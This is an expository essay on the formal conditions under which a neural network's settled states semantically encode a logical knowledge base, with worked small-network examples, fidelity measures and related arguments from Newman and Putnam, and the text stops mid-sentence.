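# When does a neural network's state space encode a logical theory?

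## Background: network states, logical interpretations and the question

An artificial neural network is a set of simple numerical units that change one another's values by a fixed rule. At any moment, the values of all the units form a list of numbers. A logical theory is a set of sentences, each true or false in any given situation, that includes everything its sentences imply. Researchers sometimes claim that the lists of numbers a network runs through encode a particular theory, such as the rules of a game or the facts about who is whose parent. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) argue in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* that a network with the right rules should do better on data that obey them. An engineer who could read the rules off the network would also have an explanation of its answers. But someone has to supply a translation between the numbers and the sentences,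 and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which translations are acceptable.

### Networks and their states

The units of a network take their name, neurons, from the brain cells they loosely resemble. Each neuron has a value, its activation, which in the simplest networks is 0 or 1. Connections run between neurons, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. To update neuron $i$, the network multiplies the value $x_j$ of every neuron $j$ that feeds into it by the weight $w_{ji}$ of the connection, sums the results, and adds a constant $b_i$, the neuron's bias. With a simple on-off threshold, the new value is

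$$x_i' = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_j w_{ji}x_j + b_i \ge 0, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Many networks replace the threshold with a smoother function, so that activations range over the real numbers, and some recent designs have more complicated update rules. The logical questions require only a set of possible states and a rule that leads from one state to the next.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez give an example with four neurons, A, B, h and C, that is small enough to run by hand. A and B have no inputs. A has bias 1 and B has bias −1, so after one update A is 1 and B is 0, whatever they were before. Both feed into h with weight 1, and h has bias −1, so h becomes 1 if at least one of them was 1 before the update. C takes the value h had before the update. If the network starts at (A, B, h, C) = (0, 1, 0, 1), one update gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and a second gives (1, 0, 1, 1), after which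 the state no longer changes.

Each of those lists is a state of the network, the vector of all its neurons' values at one moment. The state space is the set of all states the network can take. Four binary neurons have 2⁴ = 16 states, and six have 64. If activations are real numbers, each state of a network with $n$ neurons is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the state space is some region of that space.

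Every network of six binary neurons has the same 64 states, whatever its weights, so the state space alone does not determine which theory a network encodes. The weights determine how the network moves through that space and where it ends up. A claim about encoding therefore concerns both the states and the movement between them, and usually focuses on the settled states, which the network stays in or keeps returning to in the long run.

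Designers often add hidden neurons purely for computing power and give a meaning only to the visible ones, typically inputs and outputs. In the example, h is hidden. It helps to compute C, but no sentence corresponds to it. When neurons are left out of the interpretation, the current visible state may not determine the next one. Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe a ring of three neurons in which each copies its neighbour, so that (1, 0, 0) leads to (0, 1, 0), then to (0, 0, 1), then back to (1, 0, 0). An observer who sees only the first neuron sees 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where a 0 is sometimes followed by another 0 and sometimes by a 1. The ring also never settles into a single state, so the settled states have to include cycles.

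### Sentences, interpretations and theories

Propositional logic starts from atoms, sentences whose internal structure it ignores. Let $A$ stand for "it is raining" and $B$ for "the street is wet". Connectives build longer sentences out of these: $\neg A$ (not A), $A \wedge B$ (A and B), $A \vee B$ (A or B), $A \to B$ (if A then B). An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom, and the truth value of every longer sentence then follows. Two atoms allow four interpretations:

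| $A$ | $B$ | $A \to B$ | $A \wedge B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | false |

The column for $A \to B$ marks the conditional as true whenever $A$ is false, which tends to surprise newcomers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) calls the match with the English "if" controversial, but the convention is standard.

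A knowledge base is a chosen set of sentences, and a model of it is an interpretation in which all of them are true. ("Model" here does not mean a neural network.) The knowledge base $\{A \to B\}$ has three models, since it rules out only rain on a dry street. Adding the sentence $A$ leaves one model, in which both atoms are true. A knowledge base entails a sentence when the sentence is true in every model of the knowledge base, so $\{A \to B,\ A\}$ entails $B$. A knowledge base that contradicts itself has no models, so it trivially entails every sentence.

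The theory is everything that follows from the knowledge base. $\{A \to B,\ A\}$ and $\{A \wedge B\}$ are different knowledge bases, but they have the same single model and therefore the same theory. Two atoms have four interpretations, which form 2⁴ = 16 sets, counting the empty one. For each set, some sentence is true in exactly those interpretations, so there are sixteen theories about $A$ and $B$, including the contradictory one, which has no models. Claiming that a network encodes a theory about rain and wet streets amounts to claiming that the network singles out one of those sixteen sets.

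First-order logic gives atomic sentences internal structure. Its sentences are about objects from some domain. Predicates stand for properties of objects or relations between them, and quantifiers express "for every" ($\forall$) and "there exists" ($\exists$). An interpretation now has to specify the domain, an object for each name and a relation for each predicate. For example, $\forall x\, \exists y\; \mathrm{Smaller}(x, y)$ means that every object is smaller than some other object. This is true if the domain is all the whole numbers, but false if it is the numbers from 1 to 10, because none of them is larger than 10. Ten objects already yield a hundred atomic sentences of the form $\mathrm{Smaller}(a, b)$, and an infinite domain yields infinitely many, so no network can have a separate neuron for each, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) point out in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*.

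A neural network might encode a theory's syntax, meaning its sentences and the rules for deriving one from another. Patterns of activity would stand for strings of symbols such as $A \wedge B$, and updates would turn these into other strings by rules that depend only on their form, such as the rule that permits a step from $A \wedge B$ to $A$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* gives a full list of such rules. A network might also encode the theory's semantics, without representing any sentences, if its states stand for the situations in which the theory is true.

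The sentences $A \wedge B$ and $B \wedge A$ are different strings, so a network that stores sentences needs a different pattern for each. But they are true in exactly the same interpretations, so a network whose states stand for situations does not distinguish them. According to d'Avila Garcez and Odense, most attempts to put logic into networks have been semantic. They name Smolensky's 1990 work as an exception because it represents symbolic structures themselves as patterns of activity.

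### Vehicle and content

A logician can stipulate an interpretation. Philosophers of mind face the harder problem of whether a physical state is really about anything, and they distinguish between a vehicle and its content. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* defines the vehicle as the physical state or structure that carries a content, and the content is the way the state represents things to be. In the four-neuron network, activation in neuron A is a candidate vehicle, and "it is raining" is a candidate content.

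Egan's example is an adding machine, and it involves two translations. The first maps the machine's physical states to symbols, here numerals, and the second maps the numerals to numbers. When the machine is put in the states that stand for 2 and 3, it goes into the state that stands for 5. Each translation needs its own justification, since someone could be right about which voltages count as the same symbol but wrong about what the symbol stands for. Interpreting a network also takes two separate decisions, such as counting every activation above 0.5 as "on" and taking "on" to mean rain.

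Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, likewise separates the question of what makes something a vehicle from the question of what content it has. Martínez also lists a widely accepted constraint, that a theory of representation must allow for misrepresentation. The philosophical notion of representation differs from the logical one on this point. Suppose neuron A is on while the sun shines. Either the neuron misrepresents the weather as rainy, or it never meant rain, and we cannot tell which from a truth table.

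### Where the question came from

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts described networks of nerve cells in propositional logic. A neuron either fires or does not, much as a proposition is either true or false, so they wrote $N_i(t)$ for the proposition that neuron $i$ fires at time $t$. They proved that in any net without loops, the firing of each neuron is equivalent to some logical combination of earlier firings of the input neurons. Conversely, they proved that for every logical expression of a suitable form, some net behaves as the expression describes.

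Their worked case is an illusion of touch. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there feels cold. Let neurons 1 and 2 be the receptors for heat and cold, and let the firing of neurons 3 and 4 go with the sensations of heat and cold. Then

$$N_3(t) \leftrightarrow N_1(t-1) \vee \big(N_2(t-3) \wedge \neg N_2(t-2)\big)$$

$$N_4(t) \leftrightarrow N_2(t-2) \wedge N_2(t-1)$$

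and McCulloch and Pitts show how to wire a net that satisfies both formulas. They add that indefinitely many differently wired nets would satisfy any such formula, and that nobody can infer a unique net from a sample of behaviour.

These formulas describe firing, which is a separate matter from whether the firing itself has content, such as "something hot is touching the skin". McCulloch and Pitts conflated the two, calling a neuron's response "factually equivalent to a proposition which proposed its adequate stimulus". Piccinini (2004), drawing on McCulloch's letters from the period, concludes that they probably meant both that propositions represent the pulses and that the pulses have propositional content. McCulloch thought the formal match between pulses and propositions was enough to give neural events mental properties, an inference Piccinini expects most readers to find fallacious.

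The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in 1940 Claude Shannon interpreted the letters of propositional logic as electrical circuits, with one connective for wiring in series and another for wiring in parallel. The logic fits the wiring, but nobody supposes that the switches represent anything. Piccinini reports the logician Frederic Fitch's complaint that McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper contains no logical calculus in the strict sense, because it has rules for forming expressions but none for deducing one expression from another.

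Later researchers used the description to build networks. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle in which researchers write rules into a network, train it on further examples, run it to draw conclusions, and then extract rules from it. Two early systems, KBANN (1994) and CILP (1999), wrote rules of the form "C if A" into networks. The four-neuron network works on the same principle, with a knowledge base of "C if A", "C if B" and the fact A. It settles in a state that represents the interpretation those rules lead to, in which A and C are true and B is false.

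Researchers have used different criteria for when a network encodes a knowledge base. Builders of rule-based networks wanted each update to apply the rules once. Others, working with networks whose updates lower a quantity called energy, wanted the lowest-energy states to match the models of the knowledge base. More recent methods penalise a network during training for breaking the rules, and the knowledge base counts as encoded when the penalty tends to zero. Odense and d'Avila Garcez proposed a single definition to cover all of these, semantic encoding, which requires the network's settled states to correspond to interpretations that determine exactly what the knowledge base entails.

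Any such definition assumes a mapping from states to interpretations, and which theory a network encodes can depend on that mapping. In the four-neuron network, A and B connect to C through h. If 1 means true and 0 means false, C is true exactly when A or B is true. If those meanings are swapped, C is true exactly when A and B are both true. Both mappings give every atom its own neuron, and nothing in the weights favours either. Judging whether a network encodes a theory therefore requires asking whether a suitable mapping exists, whether it is more than an arbitrary choice, and whether it is the only one. The second question matters because a mapping chosen without limits can make almost any network encode almost any theory.

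## Stating the claim exactly: the map, the settled states and how they combine

To judge a mapping, we need it written down, along with several other choices that informal claims leave out. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025) give a definition that makes these choices explicit in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, the journal version of their 2022 paper. A complete claim has the form "the network $N$, with these visible neurons and this update rule, semantically encodes the knowledge base $L$ of this logic under the encoding map $i$ and the aggregation $Agg$." Changing any one of these can change which theory the network encodes, and networks of two and four neurons are enough to show this.

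### The encoding map

The encoding map is a function from network states to sets of interpretations:

$$i : X \to 2^{\mathcal{M}}$$

Here $X$ is the state space, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all interpretations of the logic, and $2^{\mathcal{M}}$ is the set of all subsets of $\mathcal{M}$. The map yields a set because a state usually doesn't determine a single interpretation. Suppose a network has one neuron for the atom A and one for B, and the language also contains an atom C. d'Avila Garcez and Odense let the state (0, 1) stand for every interpretation in which A is false and B is true, whatever the value of C. The only condition on all encoding maps is that two states that agree on every visible neuron must map to the same set, even if their hidden neurons differ.

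In a neurons-as-atoms map, each atom gets its truth value from one neuron. A function $r$ pairs atoms with visible neurons, one to one, and a function $g$ turns an activation into a truth value, for example 1 into true and 0 into false. An interpretation $M$ can belong to $i(x)$ only if

$$M(Q) = g(x_{r(Q)}) \quad \text{for every atom } Q \text{ that has a neuron.}$$

The same $g$ applies to the whole network, so an interpreter may read 1 as false everywhere, but not as true in neuron A and false in neuron B.

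### The settled states

If a network has finitely many states, its settled states are those that some run visits infinitely often, and every run ends up among them.

Real-valued activations need a wider definition. A neuron that halves its value at each update gets ever closer to 0 from a start of 1, but never arrives. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore count $x$ as settled if some run approaches it along an endless sequence of times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$:

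$$\lim_{k\to\infty} N^{t_k}(x_0) = x$$

where $N^t(x_0)$ is the state after $t$ updates from $x_0$. They call the set of all such states $X_{inf}$. The framework covers networks whose runs approach this set, and the two researchers leave chaotic networks for later work.

Many familiar networks are feed-forward, which means that no connection leads back to an earlier layer. If such a network runs freely, the biases of the input neurons overwrite their starting values, and a network of $k$ layers reaches a fixed state after $k$ updates. The four-neuron network for "C if A" and "C if B" did this. In practice, engineers usually hold the input neurons at chosen values while the rest of the network updates. Each input then has one settled state, and the settled states are the network's input-output pairs.

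Some recurrent networks never come to rest. To explain why their cycles should count, Odense and d'Avila Garcez use the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers see extending outward at one moment and inward at the next. Both readings fit the drawing, so a viewer who alternates between them is not making a mistake. A network could likewise move among several models of one knowledge base.

### A network that alternates between two models

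Their smallest example has two neurons, A and B, and no hidden ones. Each has a bias of 2, a connection of weight −1 to itself and a connection of weight −1.5 to the other. With the step function, A becomes 1 if $2 - A - 1.5B \ge 0$, and B becomes 1 if $2 - B - 1.5A \ge 0$. Both neurons update at once, which gives four transitions:

| State (A, B) | Total input to A | Total input to B | Next state |
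|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | (0, 0) |

The network reaches the cycle between (0, 0) and (1, 1) within one update from any starting state, so those are its settled states. If 1 means true, (0, 0) maps to the interpretations in which both atoms are false, and (1, 1) maps to those in which both are true.

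The definition requires a single set of interpretations for the whole network, so the aggregation combines these two sets. Union keeps every interpretation that belongs to at least one settled state. Here it yields the interpretations in which A and B have the same truth value, which are exactly the models of $A \leftrightarrow B$ ("A if and only if B"). Intersection keeps only the interpretations that belong to every settled state. No interpretation makes A both true and false, so intersection yields the empty set.

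Union is the sensible choice because each settled state fixes the truth values of both atoms, so the states are complete alternatives. The same holds for neurons-as-atoms maps in general, because if two settled states differ on the truth value of any atom, no interpretation agrees with both and the intersection is empty. Each state of this network therefore represents something stronger than $A \leftrightarrow B$, and only the cycle as a whole represents the biconditional itself.

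The result depends on the neurons updating together. If they take turns instead, with A first, the network goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), then to (0, 1). It never returns to (0, 0), because a neuron that is on alone stays on when its turn comes, and from (1, 1) only one neuron can switch off at a time. The settled states are now (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their union contains the models of $A \vee B$. The theory is different even though the weights, the map and the aggregation are the same. Odense and d'Avila Garcez raise the issue of timing for Hopfield networks, a class of recurrent networks whose convergence to a stable state depends on updating the neurons one at a time.

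What the network encodes also depends on which neurons are visible. If B is hidden and both neurons update together, the visible part of the cycle is A switching between 0 and 1. The union then contains every interpretation, so the network encodes only logical truths.

### Patterns that pick out atoms

A distributed-atoms map avoids the need for a separate neuron for every atom. It uses some neurons to indicate which atom the state is about, and others to give its truth value. Each atom $Q$ has a set of neurons $o(Q)$, a pattern $h(Q)$ over those neurons, and a truth-value neuron $r(Q)$. The rule is:

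$$\text{if the neurons } o(Q) \text{ show the pattern } h(Q), \text{ then } M(Q) = g(x_{r(Q)}) \text{ for every } M \in i(x).$$

If they show some other pattern, the state leaves $Q$ open. Two different atoms must differ in their pattern or in their truth-value neuron, so that the map never confuses them. One truth-value neuron can therefore serve many atoms, each under its own pattern. With no pattern neurons at all, the definition reduces to neurons-as-atoms. (The full version also lets one atom have several patterns, which helps when a predicate occurs more than once in the knowledge base.)

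Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the map with a first-order example. It has four objects, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and two predicates, $R_1$ and $R_2$, which give eight atoms and $2^8 = 256$ interpretations. The knowledge base $L$ has five sentences. The first, $\forall x\,(R_1(x) \leftrightarrow R_2(x))$, means that the two predicates apply to the same objects. The other four make $R_1$ true of $a$, $b$ and $c$ and false of $d$. Only one of the 256 interpretations is a model of $L$.

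The network has four neurons, $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The first pair names an object, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ give the truth values of $R_1$ and $R_2$ for that object. Each $x$ neuron has no bias and a connection of weight 1 to itself, so it keeps whatever value it starts with. Both $x$ neurons feed into both $y$ neurons with weight 1, and the $y$ neurons have a bias of −0.5. Each $y$ neuron therefore becomes 1 exactly when at least one $x$ neuron is 1. There are four settled states:

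| Settled state ($x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2$) | Object | What the state fixes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | $a$ | $R_1(a)$ and $R_2(a)$ are true |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | $b$ | $R_1(b)$ and $R_2(b)$ are true |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | $c$ | $R_1(c)$ and $R_2(c)$ are true |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | $d$ | $R_1(d)$ and $R_2(d)$ are false |

Each state fixes two atoms and leaves the other six open, so it maps to a set of $2^6 = 64$ interpretations. The four sets are compatible because they concern different objects. Intersecting them one at a time reduces the 64 interpretations to 16, then 4, then 1, and the one that remains is the model of $L$. Their union would contain all 175 interpretations that match the network on at least one object. Some of these match it on $d$ but make $R_1(a)$ true and $R_2(a)$ false, which violates the first sentence of $L$.

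The universal sentence in $L$ is true partly because the example restricts the logic to interpretations whose domain consists of the four named objects. If a domain could contain a fifth, unnamed object, no state of the network would fix whether $R_1$ and $R_2$ agree on it. The intersection would then include interpretations in which they disagree, and the network would no longer encode the universal sentence.

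The same construction works for more realistic networks. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe one that takes two images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and has an output neuron for "the first digit is smaller than the second". The domain is the set of images. Each pair of images yields one settled state, in which the pixel values pick out an atom and the output neuron gives its truth value. Intersecting over all possible pairs leaves a single interpretation of "smaller than", which is the relation the network computes.

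Odense and d'Avila Garcez aggregate by union if every settled state maps to a set of models of $L$, and by intersection otherwise. Four of the five families of methods they compare use union. But their rule depends on $L$, so applying it requires already having a theory in mind. It would be safer to decide from the map alone, using union when all states fix the same atoms and intersection when different states fix different ones. Some networks would fit neither case. For example, if the four-neuron network kept switching its verdict on $a$ while its verdicts on the other objects stayed the same, intersection would give the empty set, and union would lose most of what the network does settle. The definition permits other aggregations, but the published examples use only these two.

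### Obeying a theory and encoding it

With the map, the settled states and the aggregation in place, the network has a single set of interpretations:

$$\mathcal{M}_N = Agg(\{i(x) : x \in X_{inf}\})$$

Let $\mathcal{M}_L$ be the set of models of the knowledge base $L$. Odense and d'Avila Garcez define two relations between the network and $L$. The network is a neural model of $L$ if

$$\emptyset \subset \mathcal{M}_N \subseteq \mathcal{M}_L,$$

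which means that $\mathcal{M}_N$ contains at least one interpretation and that all its members are models of $L$. The network is a semantic encoding of $L$ if, in addition, for every knowledge base $L'$ in the language,

$$L \vDash L' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathcal{M}_N \subseteq \mathcal{M}_{L'}.$$

The symbol $\vDash$ stands for entailment. The condition means that whatever is true throughout $\mathcal{M}_N$ follows from $L$, and the other way round.

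A network can be a neural model of many theories but semantically encode only one. Take a network that always ends up in (1, 1), with A and B as its atoms. It is a neural model of $A \leftrightarrow B$, $A$, $A \vee B$ and five more of the sixteen theories about A and B, since eight of them are true when both atoms are true. But it semantically encodes only $A \wedge B$. A researcher who checks that a network never breaks a rule has shown that it is a neural model of the rule. To show that the network encodes the rule, the researcher must also check that its settled states cover every truth assignment the rule allows. The two-neuron network that alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1) passes this second check for $A \leftrightarrow B$.

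Without the requirement that $\mathcal{M}_N$ be nonempty, the two-neuron network under intersection would count as a neural model of every knowledge base, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The requirement also means that no network can encode a contradictory knowledge base. According to the paper's commentary, an empty $\mathcal{M}_N$ satisfies the condition trivially, but the formula excludes it.

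That restriction also applies to a third definition, which concerns classes of networks. A class of networks and a logic are semantically equivalent if every knowledge base of the logic has a semantic encoding in the class, and every network in the class semantically encodes some knowledge base. Read strictly, no class of networks is equivalent to ordinary propositional logic, because it allows knowledge bases such as $A \wedge \neg A$, which have no models. A logic can meet the definition only if all its knowledge bases have models. Penalty logic meets this condition. It assigns a penalty for violating each sentence, and the models are the interpretations with the lowest total penalty, so at least one always exists.

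### Why the definition uses entailment

For propositional logic with finitely many atoms, the condition for a semantic encoding is equivalent to requiring that $\mathcal{M}_N$ and $\mathcal{M}_L$ be the same set. If $\mathcal{M}_N$ lacked one of the models of $L$, some sentence would be true in all of $\mathcal{M}_N$ but false in the missing model, so $L$ would not entail it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez generally prove that a network is a semantic encoding by showing that the two sets are equal.

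In first-order logic, equality is often impossible. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if a knowledge base in an ordinary (countable) vocabulary has an infinite model, it has models of every infinite size. These models form a proper class, a collection too large to be a set. Since $\mathcal{M}_N$ is a set by definition, no network can match the full collection under any map or aggregation.

Entailment requires only enough models to settle what follows from $L$. For example, the rational numbers and the real numbers both satisfy the axioms for an order with no first or last point, in which there is always another point between any two. The reals form a larger infinity, but the axioms settle every first-order sentence about the order, so no such sentence is true of the rationals and false of the reals. A network whose $\mathcal{M}_N$ contained only the rationals would therefore semantically encode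 the axioms.

The condition ranges over knowledge bases in the language, so it also depends on what the language can express. Suppose the language contains the atoms $A$ and $B$ but no connectives, and a network always ends up in $(1, 0)$. The only sentence true in that interpretation is $A$, and $\{A\}$ entails nothing else, so the network semantically encodes $\{A\}$. If we add negation to the language, $\neg B$ is also true throughout $\mathcal{M}_N$ but does not follow from $A$, so the same network encodes $\{A, \neg B\}$ instead.

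### Partial fit

Trained networks rarely satisfy a knowledge base exactly, and engineers do not always want them to, since the data may contradict the rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore introduce fidelity measures, which take a network, a map, an aggregation and a knowledge base, and return a number from 0 to 1. The number must be 1 exactly when the network is a neural model of the knowledge base. Perfect fidelity thus shows that the network satisfies the theory, which is a weaker condition than encoding it. For example, the network that always ends up in (1, 1) has fidelity 1 to $A \leftrightarrow B$ but does not encode it.

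Ordinary accuracy is a fidelity measure. Odense and d'Avila Garcez show this by rewriting labelled training examples as a knowledge base, with one sentence per example, such as "this input has label 3". A network that labels all the examples correctly is then a neural model of its training set. They present this as a way to frame standard training as a type of semantic encoding, but the network does not meet their own definition of one. Like any classifier that generalises, it also assigns labels to inputs outside the training set, and the training sentences entail nothing about those inputs.

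One common measure uses probability. It applies to networks that behave randomly or that output probabilities, and it gives the chance that the network's interpretation is a model of $L$. d'Avila Garcez and Odense take three output neurons that give $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and the knowledge base $\{Y_1 \wedge Y_2 \wedge \neg Y_3\}$. The fidelity is

$$0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.192.$$

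Multiplying like this assumes that the three atoms are independent. Without that assumption, the same three probabilities would be compatible with any fidelity from 0 to 0.4, so the claim should state the assumption explicitly.

In a second example, from Odense and d'Avila Garcez, two random output neurons are both on with probability 0.16 and both off with probability 0.21. The knowledge base requires exactly one of them to be on, so the fidelity is 0.63. The paper gives it as 0.37, which is the probability of breaking the rule.

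Another common measure uses fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. Each sentence comes with an interval in which its truth value should lie. For each interpretation in $\mathcal{M}_N$, the measure scores each sentence as 1 minus the distance between its truth value and its interval, then combines these scores into one. The fidelity is the lowest combined score over all of $\mathcal{M}_N$. Odense and d'Avila Garcez apply this to the two-neuron network, with a knowledge base that requires $A \vee B$ to be at least 0.75 true and $\neg A \vee \neg B$ at least 0.5 true. When both atoms are true, the sentences score 1 and 0.5. When both are false, they score 0.25 and 1. If the combined score is the lower of the two, the fidelity is 0.25. The definition also allows an average, which gives a fidelity of 0.625 for the same network and knowledge base. A fidelity figure therefore means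 little unless the author also reports how the scores were combined.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense also propose a general-purpose measure, based on the Hausdorff distance between $\mathcal{M}_N$ and $\mathcal{M}_L$. To compute it, take the member of $\mathcal{M}_N$ that lies farthest from $\mathcal{M}_L$, and the member of $\mathcal{M}_L$ that lies farthest from $\mathcal{M}_N$. The larger of these two distances is $d$, and the proposed fidelity is $(d_{max} - d)/d_{max}$, where $d_{max}$ is the largest value that $d$ can take. For the distance between two interpretations, one option is the share of atoms on which they differ.

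This proposal conflicts with the definition of a fidelity measure. Let $L$ be $\{A \leftrightarrow B\}$, and take the network that always ends up in (1, 1). It is a neural model of $L$, so its fidelity should be 1. But $L$ has another model, in which both atoms are false, and that model differs from the network's only interpretation on every atom. Hence $d = d_{max} = 1$, and the fidelity is 0. A one-sided distance, which looks only at how far the members of $\mathcal{M}_N$ lie from $\mathcal{M}_L$, gives the right answer:

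| Interpretations in $\mathcal{M}_N$ | Relation to $A \leftrightarrow B$ | Two-sided fidelity | One-sided fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| both true; both false | semantic encoding | 1 | 1 |
| both true | neural model only | 0 | 1 |
| A true and B false | neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By the two-sided measure, a network that always breaks the rule scores higher than one that always keeps it, so training a network to maximise that score could push it away from the rule. With finitely many interpretations, the one-sided distance satisfies the definition, provided that $\mathcal{M}_N$ is not empty. In propositional logic with finitely many atoms, the two-sided distance is zero exactly when $\mathcal{M}_N = \mathcal{M}_L$, so it is still useful for measuring how far a network is from encoding a theory, as opposed to merely obeying it.

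### Which maps are acceptable

Each claim comes with a set of candidate maps, which the definition takes as given without testing whether they are reasonable. Odense and d'Avila Garcez want maps to be "natural" but "impose no hard requirements", because the right constraints may depend on the network and the logic. They do mention some possible constraints. For logics with graded truth values, one could require that a small change in the state produce only a small change in the interpretation. One could also require that no atom's truth value ever fall as the network updates. The two-neuron network would fail that requirement, since both atoms go from true to false in every cycle.

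Even the neurons-as-atoms definition does not fully determine $i(x)$. It excludes any interpretation that disagrees with the state, but it does not require $i(x)$ to include every interpretation that agrees. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use this freedom to encode logic programs, mapping each state to the one interpretation that agrees with it and makes every atom without a neuron false. But the definition also allows the state (0, 0) of the two-neuron network to map to the empty set. The union would then contain only the interpretation in which both atoms are true, and the network would encode $A \wedge B$ instead of $A \leftrightarrow B$. To prevent this, a claim should specify which interpretations each state maps to.

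The network's dynamics do not compensate for a loose choice of maps. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that encodings carry over between networks that move through their states in the same way. Suppose a function $f$ pairs the states of $N_1$ one to one with those of $N_2$, and applying $f$ after an update gives the same result as applying it before: $f(N_1(x)) = N_2(f(x))$. Then whatever $N_2$ encodes under the map $i$, $N_1$ encodes under the map that first applies $f$ and then $i$, provided that this combined map is also a candidate. Only that last condition can block the transfer. If every map is a candidate, a network with a single settled state encodes any consistent propositional knowledge base.

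## Why a mapping chosen without limits proves nothing

If an interpreter may use any encoding map at all, a network with a single settled state encodes every knowledge base that has a model. The proof takes a few lines. Call the settled state $x^*$, pick a knowledge base $L$, and define the map by

$$i_L(x^*) = \mathcal{M}_L,$$

with any values we like for the states that differ visibly from $x^*$. The aggregation has only one set to combine, so union and intersection both return that set, and $\mathcal{M}_N = \mathcal{M}_L$. The set is not empty, because $L$ has a model. A sentence is true throughout it exactly when $L$ entails the sentence. Both conditions for a semantic encoding therefore hold.

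Odense and d'Avila Garcez state the result for any knowledge base, but their definition excludes contradictory ones. First-order logic also needs an extra step, because the models of $L$ may be too numerous to form a set. If the vocabulary is countable, the map needs only the models whose domain is a set of whole numbers. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, every sentence that $L$ does not entail is false in at least one of these models, so together they determine what follows from $L$.

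The four-neuron network that computes C from A and B always settles in (1, 0, 1, 1). This state encodes the axioms for an ordering under one map, a family tree under another, and the claim that it is raining on a dry street under a third. Changing the weights makes no difference as long as the network still has a settled state. Everything specific to the theory comes from the map $i_L$, and writing down $i_L$ requires already knowing which interpretations are models of $L$.

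Extra settled states make no difference, since the map can send all of them to $\mathcal{M}_L$. The number of models and the number of settled states matter only if each state has to stand for a single interpretation. A network with $k$ visibly different settled states can then encode, under union, any propositional theory with between 1 and $k$ models, and no others. Odense and d'Avila Garcez instead say that whether an unrestricted map exists depends only on these two numbers.

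### Structure and number

The same difficulty arose earlier in the philosophy of physics. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure. Landini calls this thesis Russell's structural realism in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*. On this view, we can know the pattern of relations among the things behind our perceptions without knowing what those things or relations are.

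The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that knowing only the structure of a relation amounts to knowing how many things there are. For example, we might learn from physics that five things stand in some relation with the structure of a finishing order in a race. If we number any five coins from 1 to 5 and say that one coin "precedes" another when its number is lower, that relation has the required structure. Numbering the coins differently gives another relation with the same structure. The claim is therefore true of any five things.

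Newman considered the answer that only real relations count, as opposed to ones that somebody has made up. He thought it would drive Russell to distinguish "important" relations from "trivial" ones, which he found much harder to defend. Anyone who asks for a "natural" encoding map takes on the same task. (Putnam's model-theoretic argument applies similar reasoning to what the words of a whole language refer to.)

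Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* describes how the trick works for computers. If a physical system has as many kinds of state as a computational model, we can pair them off and define a transition relation on the physical states by copying the model's transitions. The two structures then match, but the copied relation may have nothing to do with what the system actually does next. For example, if three states follow one another in a cycle, no one-to-one relabelling turns them into a machine that stays in whatever state it starts in. Having the same number of states is therefore not enough to match a system's actual behaviour over time, but it is enough for a semantic encoding, because the definition of a semantic encoding ignores the order in which a network visits its settled states.

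### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that requiring a mapping to respect the actual order of events rules out few mappings. He was arguing against the version of functionalism that explains having a mind as running the right computation. His theorem concerns finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each. Putnam claimed that every ordinary open system, meaning any everyday object exposed to outside influences, implements every such automaton.

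Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof for automata that take no input. A system implements such an automaton over a period of time if some function $f$ maps the system's physical states to the automaton's states so that, whenever the system passes from $p$ to $q$, the automaton's transition table leads from $f(p)$ to $f(q)$.

Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam's first premise is that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it and altering it slightly. Next, cut the period into seven one-minute intervals, and let $s_1$ be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ those of the second, and so on. Since no state recurs, no two of these sets overlap. Now choose an automaton that alternates between states A and B,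 so that over seven steps it runs A B A B A B A. Define two physical states of the rock:

$$a = s_1 \vee s_3 \vee s_5 \vee s_7, \qquad b = s_2 \vee s_4 \vee s_6.$$

The rock is in $a$ whenever it is in one of the total states from an odd-numbered minute, and in $b$ whenever it is in one from an even-numbered minute. If $f$ takes $a$ to A and $b$ to B, the rock goes through the automaton's sequence exactly. A different grouping of the same seven minutes gives a different automaton:

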